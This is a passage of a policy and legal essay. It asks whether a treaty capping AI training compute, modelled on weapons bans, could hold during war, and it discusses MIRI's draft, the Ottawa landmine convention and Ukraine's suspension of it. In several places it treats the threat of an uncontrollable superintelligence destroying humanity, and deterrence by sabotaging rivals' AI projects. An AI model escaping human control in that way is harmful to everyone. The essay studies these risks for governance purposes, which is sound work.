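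Scher and colleagues fear a harm that does not depend on what the trainer wants, because they argue that developers cannot reliably set an AI system's goals with present methods. On this view, a superintelligence that a company built to cure diseases would be as dangerous as one that an army built to win a war. A ban based on purpose would exempt the company's project, so the draft instead limits the size of training runs, whoever conducts them and for whatever reason.

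Scher and colleagues contrast their draft with the protocol that bans blinding laser weapons, which covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. That wording would not stop somebody from making such a device by accident, and they want their agreement to prevent accidents too. The chemical convention is less strict. It does not treat a plant as a weapons factory for unavoidably making a toxic by-product, provided that the by-product stays within 3 per cent of total output and the plant is open to inspection. Anyone who shares MIRI's fears would reject a similar allowance for superintelligence created by accident.

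The case for ignoring purpose is stronger if a government mainly fears losing control of the AI system itself, because the developer's good intentions give no protection against that. If it mainly fears that terrorists will use AI to design germs, or that dictators will use it to watch their citizens, purpose matters a great deal and a rule modelled on the chemical convention would make sense.

A compute cap would also require an army to give up much more than the chemical convention does. Under the convention, an army gives up poisoning people but keeps every other use of chemistry, from explosives to clean water, and the civilian economy loses almost nothing. The cap would deny both the army and the economy every new model above a certain size, including models used only for tasks like scheduling repairs. It would forbid the same models in wartime, but losing them would be more painful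 then.

### A number that stands in for intent

MIRI's draft still relies partly on purpose. Its Article I forbids parties to "seek to develop" superintelligence, but a government could deny that it intended to do so. Article II(2)(a) therefore requires the parties to assume that AI development aims to create superintelligence if it lacks the Technical Body's authorisation and violates the limits in Article IV. The size of an unauthorised run is enough to establish its aim, without a memo or a witness.

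This resembles the "types and quantities" condition, because in both cases the amount is evidence of the aim. The chemical convention, however, compares the amount with the holder's explanation. A large city's waterworks may keep many tonnes of chlorine because it treats a lot of water, while far less sarin would be too much for a laboratory testing gas masks. The convention sets some fixed limits, such as the one-tonne allowance for the most dangerous chemicals, but most toxic chemicals have no ceiling. Article II(2)(a) applies the same figure to a model that designs drugs and one that plans cyberattacks, and has no wording that would let a developer rebut the assumption by proving a harmless aim.

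The exceptions make purpose relevant again, because the Technical Body may authorise larger runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that it judges safe. Officials would then examine a developer's reasons before the run, instead of reconstructing them years later as the investigators of Kafr Zeita had to. That is an improvement for a technology whose worst failure might leave nobody to investigate. But the United States and China can each veto such permissions, so a country at war with either would need its enemy's consent to train a large medical model.

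The main gain from a numerical cap is clarity. Scher and colleagues point out that such caps are common in treaties because they prevent disputes over the meaning of words. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A 160-kiloton test would have broken that limit whatever its purpose. Under the draft's similarly strict counting rules, officials would count FLOP both in standard 16-bit equivalents and in the format actually used, then take the higher figure, so a developer could not lower the count by choosing a different number format.

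Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are legal with approval, but the draft still does not make clear whether a developer who skips the approval has violated "the limits described in Article IV". If so, the assumption would cover runs of a size that Scher and colleagues say has so far produced only models that seem innocuous. Even under a clear rule, a violation may be hard to prove. Chemists can find traces of gas in soil months after its use, whereas the evidence of a finished training run is mostly on computers that the suspect controls.

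This makes the agreement considerably harder to accept. Dozens of existing models already exceed the cap, and anyone who trained a similar one without permission would be presumed to be trying to build something able to destroy humanity. Speed limits also apply to careful drivers for convenience, but a speeding ticket does not accuse the driver of trying to kill someone. Combined with the draft's rule on Protective Actions, the presumption could make a medical training run that exceeded the cap part of the legal case for bombing the data centre.

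Drafters could delete the assumption without losing much clarity, since Article IV forbids runs above the cap anyway. But they would lose the link between exceeding the cap and the more serious offence of seeking superintelligence, and therefore part of the justification for using force.

The cap also sits below the level at which Scher and colleagues expect models to become dangerous, to allow for better training methods. A government at war could argue that a training run slightly over the cap would be useful and almost certainly safe, and it might be right. A government about to drop chlorine on a town can't make a similar argument, because hurting people with the gas is the harm the ban exists to prevent. The best answer to the argument for exceeding the cap is that nobody knows where the dangerous level lies, and that a government under attack is badly placed to estimate it. Every government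 at war would be tempted to judge the margin in its own favour.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in AI. They also grant that bans are usually not the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but defend this one because they consider superintelligence uniquely dangerous. A government that agreed would have little reason to want an exception for war, since a superintelligence it could not control would be no use against an enemy. A government that was only partly convinced would have to weigh a certain loss now against an uncertain danger later.

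An AI treaty could instead use its FLOP thresholds the way the Chemical Weapons Convention uses its schedules. Listing a chemical there brings in inspectors, but whether anyone has broken the ban depends on the purpose. MIRI's lower threshold, above which developers must report their training runs, already works partly this way. Armies would find such a treaty much easier to accept, in war as well as in peace. But a state that built a catastrophic system with honest intentions would not have broken the ban.

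## Why is general-purpose AI harder to ban absolutely than a weapon?

The chemical convention's absolute clause deprives an army of only one narrow method of fighting. People who doubt that such a clause would work for general-purpose AI point to four differences: outsiders cannot tell a military AI system from a civilian one, economies and armed forces both depend on the technology, it carries no stigma like that of nerve gas, and its military value is high and rising. All four claims have some merit, though some are stronger objections to a ban on military AI than to a compute cap.

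### Telling military AI from civilian AI

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They divided the history into 29 episodes, because some technologies changed over time, and scored each episode on two qualities. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology.

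How easily military and civilian versions of a technology can be told apart depends on what they look like, whether they are developed differently, where they are deployed, and how quickly the civilian version can be converted to military use. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the Soviet missile force, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limits on missiles.

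Military AI would be hard to tell apart from civilian AI. The same chips can train a customer-service model and a targeting model, in the same building and with much the same methods, and satellites could photograph neither model. Vaynman and Volpe expect any sign of military purpose to lie deep in a system's code, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, doubt that such access would be enough. They recall that inspectors once measured neutrons to distinguish a Moscow missile banned by a 1987 treaty from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. They know of no comparable measurement for AI, because methods for interpreting neural networks do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

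A compute cap avoids much of this difficulty because it applies regardless of purpose. Counting arithmetic steps is closer to counting neutrons than to guessing at intentions. But the cap would forbid large new training runs while letting people run existing models. Because the same chips do both jobs, inspectors would have to tell training from running. A data centre can switch between the two very quickly, whereas Soviet missiles took years to move from open pads into silos.

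### A technology that armies and economies share

Vaynman and Volpe treat integration as an espionage problem because an inspector who checks a widely used technology also sees other things the host wants to keep secret. Nuclear energy posed little risk of this kind. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear plants, but mentioned no danger to the rest of the economy or the army.

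By the late 1970s, armies, shipping companies and surveyors had all come to rely on satellites. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, which could approach a satellite to repair or wreck it. The United States refused, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information inspectors might gather could create "an unacceptable risk".

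Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Military uses | Civilian uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | Yes | Few | Few | Agreements |
| Warships since 1869 | Yes | Many | Many | Agreements, without inspections |
| Nuclear technology | No | Few | Few | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
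| Chemical weapons | No | Few | Many | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Biological weapons since 1953 | No | Few | Many | Agreement without a verification system |
| Satellites since 1970 | No | Many | Many | Talks, no agreement |
| Cyber weapons | No | Many | Many | Talks, no agreement |
| Motor vehicles | No | Many | Many | None |

The scores leave some room for judgment. Chemical and biological weapons receive the same scores, yet Vaynman and Volpe place only the biological weapons of recent decades in the dead zone. The Biological Weapons Convention is therefore the only agreement there, and it has an absolute clause. States can evidently promise "never in any circumstances" without any way to check on each other, although the secret Soviet programme showed that such a promise may be worth little.

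Chemical and biological weapons also have a narrow military role. When armies renounced them, they lost equipment that only specialised units handled, even if civilian industry relied heavily on the same materials. Apart from its effect on espionage, integration is therefore a rough measure of what a state gives up in wartime by keeping its promise. None of the five treaties with absolute clauses banned something that armies use in nearly everything they do.

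General-purpose AI is harder to ban than a weapon partly because it has so many uses. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists military uses that run from logistics, training and predictive maintenance to command and the choice of targets. The organisation thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a single weapon that states could define and regulate in isolation. Private companies also lead its development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons, as Fujimoto and Benz note, citing an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. A government can order its generals to destroy a stockpile, but to keep a compute cap it must also restrain companies whose value depends on their next model, even while it needs their help to fight.

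AI is not among the 29 episodes, because the data end in 2020 and include only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only support weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors. They think most of these would have belonged in the dead zone, and no treaty limits them, but they also say states have had little to gain from limiting them. General-purpose AI resembles electricity at least as much as it resembles a gun. But if the fears of Scher and colleagues are justified, states would have far more to gain from limiting AI than they had from limiting electricity, so the record of other supporting technologies would be a poor guide to AI.

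Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Their argument is about limits on military uses, which inspectors would have to distinguish from civilian ones. It applies less to a cap on all large training runs, where the main remaining obstacle is what inspectors would learn about other work in the building.

### Stigma

Stigma makes leaders unwilling to be seen breaking a rule even when they are desperate, which is the situation absolute clauses are meant for. Russia and Ukraine each deny using tear gas against the other's soldiers. By contrast, governments that use AI in war tend to advertise it. Human Rights Watch notes that the United States has described using AI to find potential targets in Iran and speed up decisions, and that senior officials gave it much of the credit for the campaign's pace. The British army tested a digital targeting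 system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, and its backers presented the cut in targeting time, from hours or days to minutes, as a way to double the army's lethality.

The disapproval that exists concerns particular uses of AI, above all machines that decide whom to kill. Human Rights Watch defends an absolute ban on mines but does not ask armies to give up AI. It wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states have rules that guarantee human control and reliable systems.

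Stigma can sometimes grow quickly, though. Most armies regarded anti-personnel mines as ordinary equipment until campaigners turned opinion against them in the 1990s. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had put them into regular use. Supporters of an AI treaty could try to do the same for superintelligence, since a machine able to destroy humanity is easy to condemn. It is harder to stigmatize training runs above 10^24 FLOP, because developers have already passed that figure many times and millions of people have used some of the resulting models for everyday tasks such as writing letters. Public horror might therefore protect a promise never to build superintelligence in wartime but do little to protect the numerical cap meant to prevent its development.

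### Military demand in 2026

The United States and its allies began an air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, American forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir and connected to Anthropic's Claude model, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Use of the system surged, according to Pentagon figures. Some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian casualties.

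At about the same time, the government was trying to punish Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". The conservative outlet RedState, in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), reported that the company already permitted weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. When talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for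 the department.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from performing national-security tasks, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Anthropic was considering a further challenge in late September.

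A defence department that went this far over two forbidden uses would be unlikely to welcome a treaty limiting the size of every future model. But it demanded lawful uses, and a treaty ratified by the United States would change what was lawful. Officials objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do, so they might accept a limit from the Senate that they would not accept from a supplier.

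Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, are less confident that legality restrains governments, arguing that national laws can fall short of human rights standards and that governments sometimes show that they do not mean to obey their own laws. If they are right, a treaty limit would have the same weakness. They also point to a draft rule that would license the US government to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose" under civilian contracts. Under that rule, the army and civil service would buy the technology on much the same terms.

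At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China both refused to sign even a non-binding declaration. Pearson concludes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, written for the European think tank ECDPM, that neither power "appears willing to cede technological advantage" for the sake of precaution. But the declaration concerned how armies use AI. A government could reject advice on that subject and still fear losing control of a much more capable system, and the two countries did agree in September to talk about such systems.

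### Autonomous weapons, the nearest case to a weapons ban

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some contain no AI. Hospitals and banks would lose nothing if these weapons were banned, and opponents have worked for years to make the idea of a machine deciding on its own to kill repugnant. Autonomous weapons therefore fit the model of the landmine convention much better than general-purpose AI does.

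Autonomous weapons are hard to recognise, because a drone that a soldier steers and one that picks its own targets may differ only in their software. Vaynman and Volpe put recent drones in the dead zone for that reason. They suggest that states should try to govern behaviour, and watch for its effects, where they cannot verify limits on a technology. A state can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for an unlawful drone strike, but it would be useless against an AI system able to kill everyone.

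Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes much the same division. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over its latest review conference, said that further talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under international humanitarian law and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

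*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the experts' draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, came close to an absolute clause with a sentence beginning "It is prohibited in all circumstances to use" lethal autonomous weapons of a certain kind. The sentence was narrower than the opening articles of the five weapons treaties because it covered use but not development or possession. It would also have added little to governments' existing obligations if, as participants in the talks have generally assumed, it covered only weapons that no army could use in keeping with existing humanitarian law, which already applies in every war. A compute cap with similar wording would forbid work that is otherwise legal.

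The December wording was not final. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) records that the group's chair presented changes in January 2026. On 4 September the experts adopted a report by consensus. It contained elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript, so the experts had agreed on some content but left open whether it would be binding.

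The review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and left that question open too. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and asked them to recommend its legal form in 2028, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before the conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

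More than a decade of talks has thus produced no binding duty even on autonomous weapons, the area of AI where a ban would most resemble existing weapons bans. This is partly because the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block the rest. Supporters of the mine and cluster munitions bans avoided that rule by negotiating their treaties elsewhere, without the largest military powers, and campaigners now suggest taking autonomous weapons to the General Assembly.

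Countries that joined the mine ban cleared minefields and destroyed their stockpiles even though Russia and the United States stayed out. A cap on AI training compute could not work the same way without the United States and China, because companies in those two countries train most of the largest models and would go on as before.

### What a cap would leave an army

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners could keep running the AI models they already had, so a state at war would not have to do without AI, though many of the objections so far assume it would. Armies could use trained models to plan fuel deliveries, translate intercepted messages and sort satellite pictures throughout a war. The models that steer drones or recognise tanks are usually small, so most of them probably fall below the draft's lowest threshold and could be trained without permission.

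Armies also have to update their models during a war, because a model starts making mistakes when the enemy changes its camouflage, radio codes or drones. The draft caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the computation that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Under that cap, an army could teach a model many new things but probably not rebuild it.

The army would lose the next generation of large models, and the loss matters most if the enemy has them. If both sides kept the cap, neither would gain an advantage, and each could fight with the tools it had. Integration would then make the cap costly to the economy but not dangerous in battle. But this reply requires each side to believe that the other is obeying, and both would know how quickly a data centre can switch from permitted work to forbidden training.

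The reply also depends on which treaty governments adopt. Miotti's broader ban would bar armies from keeping today's largest systems, so an absolute clause would demand much more of a state under attack.

### Whether superintelligence could win a war

The strongest case for an absolute limit on AI is that the forbidden system may have no military value. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a general who builds one to win destroys his own country along with the enemy's. He would have no reason to build it even if the enemy was building one, because a second superintelligence would not protect him from the first. A state at war would then give up less by keeping a promise not to build superintelligence than by keeping a promise not to lay mines, which do stop infantry.

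Germ weapons are a partial precedent. When President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, he cited the weapons' unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable effects. Three years later the Biological Weapons Convention banned them absolutely. Governments find it easier to renounce a weapon permanently if they doubt they could control whom it harms.

However, the argument does not cover every training run that a compute cap forbids. The draft's cap leaves a safety margin, so breaking it would be self-defeating only if the run was large enough to produce an uncontrollable AI.

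Governments may also judge the danger differently. Pearson says Washington and Beijing both regard dominance in AI as central to their long-term power. That view makes sense only if they expect to control what they build. A leader who expected to control the AI would see the cap as an obstacle to winning, and one who was unsure might gamble on exceeding it.

Leaders facing defeat will accept risks that they would have refused in peacetime. Suppose, for example, that a government values victory at 100 and human extinction at 0, and believes that a superintelligence would bring one or the other. If the alternative is a compromise peace worth 60, building the system looks worthwhile only if the government puts the chance of losing control below 40 per cent. If the alternative is a crushing defeat worth 10, it looks worthwhile at any chance below 90 per cent. These figures are invented and leave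 out everyone else's interests.

Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would threaten to sabotage any state that made a bid for AI dominance. The threat could deter a government whether or not it believed it could control the resulting AI. It would deter much less once the two sides were already bombing each other, since the data centres might be targets anyway.

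A government certain that developing an AI system would lead to catastrophe would abstain without an absolute clause, and a government sure it could control the system would probably go ahead despite one. The clause could matter to a government between these two, because it would give cautious officials a legal argument when their leaders most wanted to take the risk. But the Soviet Union ran a secret germ weapons programme in breach of a treaty ban, which is a reason not to expect much from such arguments.

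## Could a state at war plead military necessity to break an AI limit?

A government that wanted to start a forbidden training run during a war would probably look for a legal reason why its promise no longer held, rather than admit to breaking it. Military necessity is the plea most people think of, but it almost always fails against a flat ban. A state under attack can also plead self-defence, a more general kind of necessity, or a fundamental change of circumstances. Whether these succeed depends much more on the treaty's wording.

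### Where military necessity counts

Some German jurists before the First World War taught that an army in extreme need could set aside the laws of war. American judges at Nuremberg rejected that idea in 1948 in the Hostages case, a trial of German generals. One defendant, Lothar Rendulic, had devastated Finnmark, in the far north of Norway, as he retreated from the Red Army in 1944. The Soviet pursuit he feared did not come. The judges still acquitted him on this charge, because the Hague Regulations allow destruction when military necessity demands it, and he had honestly believed that it did. But they added that necessity cannot excuse breaking a rule that has no such exception, even if obeying it means losing the war.

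The 1954 Hague Convention protects cultural property such as churches, museums and archives, but it has an exception for military necessity. Article 4(1) forbids armies to attack such places or to use them in ways that expose them to attack. Article 4(2) lets a party waive those duties "only in cases where military necessity imperatively requires such a waiver". A commander whose troops are under fire from a cathedral tower may therefore shell the tower if nothing else will work.

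Britain and the United States insisted on the waiver, yet the United States did not join the convention until 2009 and Britain until 2017. A 1999 protocol narrowed the waiver for its own parties, who may attack a protected building only if its function has made it a military objective and they have no feasible alternative. Article 4 of the convention also bans looting and reprisals against cultural property, and the waiver covers neither, since armies don't need to loot museums to win battles.

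An AI treaty could copy the waiver and let a party exceed the compute cap when military necessity imperatively required it. This would probably work badly because a model trained under the waiver would still exist after the war, and its owners could copy it. Shelling a tower affects one building, and the reason for doing it ends when the snipers leave. Two parties at war with each other could also both claim the waiver, each citing the other's new model.

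### Necessity and self-defence outside the law of war

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that writes down and develops international law, set out a broader excuse in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 25, a state may plead necessity for breaking many kinds of duty, in war or peace, if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach also must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed, or of the international community as a whole. Article 25(2)(a) rules out the plea if the duty itself "excludes the possibility of invoking necessity".

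Articles of War's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*, an analysis of the landmine ban, concludes that the words "never under any circumstances" appear to exclude a plea of necessity. The International Law Commission's commentary adds that a rule can exclude the plea without saying so, if states made the rule for situations of extreme peril. Rules on how armies fight meet that condition, but a limit on AI training might not, because it would mostly operate in peacetime. Its drafters would therefore be wise to exclude the plea expressly.

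Even a successful plea of necessity would excuse a breach only temporarily. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea for abandoning its part of a Danube dam project that it had agreed with Czechoslovakia. The court explained that necessity can excuse a breach but cannot end a treaty, so the duty applies again once the peril passes.

A state under attack might argue instead that no treaty can take away its right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The World Court dealt with a version of this argument in 1996, when it answered the General Assembly's question about whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The judges wrote that an unlawful weapon "does not become lawful by reason of its being used for a legitimate purpose". But no treaty then banned nuclear weapons comprehensively. The Court found that using them would generally violate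 the law of war, but it could not decide whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this finding, and the Court's president cast the deciding vote in favour.

A less famous passage of the opinion has more bearing on AI. Some states had argued that environmental treaties already prohibited the use of nuclear weapons. The Court asked whether the parties had intended those treaties as "obligations of total restraint during military conflict". It concluded that they had not meant to give up self-defence to protect the environment, although a state must consider environmental harm when judging what is necessary and proportionate.

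A compute cap resembles an environmental treaty more than a weapons ban in this respect, because it regulates a largely civilian activity that goes on mostly in peacetime. If the text did not mention war, judges could easily read it the same way. An absolute clause would be strong evidence that the parties intended total restraint even in war.

### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the landmine convention

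Ukraine is the only state to have tried to free itself from the landmine convention during a war. Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two officers in its defence ministry's legal department, explained the decision in *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Articles of War, 2025). After joining the convention, Ukraine cut its stock from about 6.4 million mines in 2006 to about 3.4 million in 2020. In 2016 and 2018 it asked the other parties, through the UN, to find a solution for members attacked by non-members. By the officers' account, nobody responded. After Russian minefields stalled a Ukrainian offensive, few Ukrainians believed campaigners who called mines ineffective.

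President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025. But under the withdrawal freeze, an ordinary withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended, so parliament passed a law on 15 July to suspend the convention. Of the 334 members present, 299 voted in favour and none against. The law took effect on 17 July, and Ukraine notified the UN the next day. According to a note accompanying the bill, Ukraine would comply again once the military threat had ended, and suspension would meanwhile allow "unlimited use of necessary types of weapons".

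In public, the Ukrainian government justified its withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention on grounds of necessity and self-defence. Petrenko (2025), in *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, quoted the ministry as saying that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" and that the treaty restricted Ukraine's rights under Article 51. The ministry called the withdrawal "necessary and proportionate" because the country's survival was at stake.

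Ukraine's legal case, however, relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental change of circumstances. *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, summarises Ukraine's argument that it had joined the landmine convention in reliance on the Budapest Memorandum, the 1994 document in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. The bill's explanatory note also cited an alleged Russian intention to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation.

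Ukraine's other legal options were little better. The analysis in Articles of War rules out necessity and also considers countermeasures, which are breaches meant to push an offending state back into compliance. A state may not use countermeasures to set aside basic humanitarian duties, and Russia had no duties under the landmine convention that it could be pushed to resume. On self-defence, the analysis distinguishes Ukraine's undoubted right to fight from the rules on how it may fight, which bind attacker and attacked alike.

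The other parties had about three months to object. Belgium, Austria and Switzerland objected on 17 October, and Norway and Colombia followed. France, Ireland, New Zealand, Australia and Britain also responded in various forms. In July, a senior UN official had written that the parties would have to settle any dispute themselves, according to Responsible Statecraft's *What use is a mine ban treaty*.

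The parties to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention met in Geneva in December 2025, without Ukraine. Their *Final report* (2025) records the finding that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations". They called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to work within the convention and invited it to a cooperative dialogue. They did not condemn Ukraine, probably because many of them sympathised with a country under invasion.

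The two Ukrainian officers had argued beforehand that such a meeting has no power to judge violations and that its opinion would carry little authority in Kyiv. They are right that it is not a court, but courts interpreting a treaty consider what its parties later agree it means. The finding is strong evidence of such agreement, although Ukraine's absence weakens it.

### Kolb's doubts

Robert Kolb reached nearly the same conclusion in his April 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, arguing that Ukraine cannot suspend the convention with immediate effect and remains bound by it during the war. But his reasoning leaves Ukraine slightly more room. Switzerland told the other parties that Ukraine's announcement had no legal effect, whereas Kolb reads the freeze as postponing the suspension until the war ends, not voiding it. A postponed suspension would still be of little use to Ukraine, which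 wants to use mines in this war.

Kolb is less certain about changed circumstances. He thinks Ukraine could argue that it consented on the unspoken condition that it would not be at a disadvantage against a non-party willing to use mines. The persistence of the war since 2022 might also count as a fundamental change. Kolb notes that the depositary has not dealt with this argument, for reasons he finds obscure, and he calls the plea's applicability "quite uncertain".

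The negotiating history may count against Ukraine. On Kolb's test, the plea fails if the parties foresaw the change. Responsible Statecraft reports that in 1997 the negotiators firmly rejected a proposal to allow suspension during wars with states outside the treaty. If the record confirms this, they considered Ukraine's kind of war and decided that the ban should apply to it. The drafters of an AI treaty could support the same argument by recording why they rejected such a proposal, or by stating in the text that the limits apply in a war with a non-party.

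### The neighbours who left, and what happened in 2026

Five of Ukraine's allies could leave the Ottawa Treaty because, unlike Ukraine, they were at peace. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Poland planned to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland planned to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

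The December finding did not make Ukraine comply. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch said in its *statement on compliance to the mine ban treaty intersessional meeting* (2026) that social media posts by Ukrainian units suggested that their army was using mines and that people in Ukraine were making them. Ukraine had not filed its annual report to the convention. By November, The National reported that campaigners had concluded more firmly, in their yearly survey *Landmine Monitor*, that Ukraine was using and producing mines, including 3D-printed mines and others dropped by drones.

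Some of the allegations date from 2022, before any talk of suspension, and the United States promised Ukraine mines in 2024. The suspension therefore looks partly like an attempt to give legal cover to a practice that had already begun. Ukraine's effort to get that cover suggests that its government still cared about the absolute clause, but evidently not enough to keep mines off the battlefield.

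The landmine convention offers mixed evidence on Kolb's worry that strict exit rules will discourage states from joining. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, but neither expects a land war. Lebanon is stronger evidence against this worry, since it joined during a conflict even though Israel, its southern neighbour, has not joined.

Human Rights Watch raises the opposite fear in *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law* (2025). It argues that states accept limits because others do too, so a government that expects its partners to suspend their commitments in a crisis may decide that negotiating a treaty is not worth the risk.

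Both fears would apply to an AI treaty, but Kolb's is more serious for a compute cap, which cannot work without the United States and China. Human Rights Watch's concern would matter more to a government that was ready to sign and wanted to know whether its rival would keep its promise during a war.

### An invented war between A and B

Suppose that State A has joined a treaty that caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. State B, which has not joined, invades A while training a model for its own army with 10^25 FLOP, ten times A's limit. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, an estimate cited in MIRI's draft, a tenfold advantage is worth about two years of progress. A has a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, which could match B's run in little more than a day.

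The first case is a strict draft, in which A has promised "never under any circumstances" to exceed the cap. A must give six months' notice to leave the treaty, and if it is at war when the notice period ends, it stays bound until the war is over, as under the landmine convention.

A's generals ask for an exception for military necessity, but their lawyers find none in the text. The lawyers then try the broader plea of necessity, which the absolute clause excludes under Article 25(2)(a). Self-defence entitles A to fight B, and A may be able to bomb B's data centre if it makes an effective contribution to B's military action. But self-defence does not entitle A to train a bigger model, because A accepted the cap as a total restraint. Changed circumstances would be very hard to argue, since the drafters provided for war in both the cap and the exit clause. A could still try Kolb's narrow argument,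 that the drafters had foreseen war but not a war against an outsider with a two-year lead.

Withdrawal helps A only if its six months' notice ran out before the invasion, so a cautious government would give notice as soon as B began building its data centre.

A still has some lawful options under the strict draft. It can keep using its existing models. It can ask the other parties for a suspension, which the general law of treaties allows if they all agree. And if the treaty caps only training and does not ban the transfer of models, an ally at peace could withdraw, train a 10^25 model six months later and give it to A. An ally that entered the war before its notice ran out would be subject to the same freeze. For the strict draft to work, it would have to ban such transfers too.

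Suppose a plain draft treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, has no clause on war, and lets a party withdraw after six months' notice if it states its reasons.

Military necessity still fails, but the broader plea of necessity is now arguable. A would say that it faces a grave and imminent peril, and that a 10^25 run cannot seriously harm anyone, since GPT-4 by outside estimates took more computation than that and has been in public use since 2023. The other parties would reply that today's methods produce a much more capable model from the same computation, and that A had other means of defence, such as attacking B's data centre. A's plea would probably fail, because the breach must be the only way to avert the peril, and a larger model is rarely a country's only way to avoid defeat.

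Self-defence is A's best plea under the plain draft. Article 14 of the International Law Commission's 2011 articles on how armed conflict affects treaties entitles a state acting in lawful self-defence to suspend a treaty to the extent that it is incompatible with that defence. These articles are not binding, and the Commission did not mean them to release states from treaties made for wartime, such as the Geneva Conventions. A would argue that an AI treaty with no war clause was not made for wartime. It could also cite the World Court's view that states had not meant their environmental treaties to deprive them of the right of self-defence.

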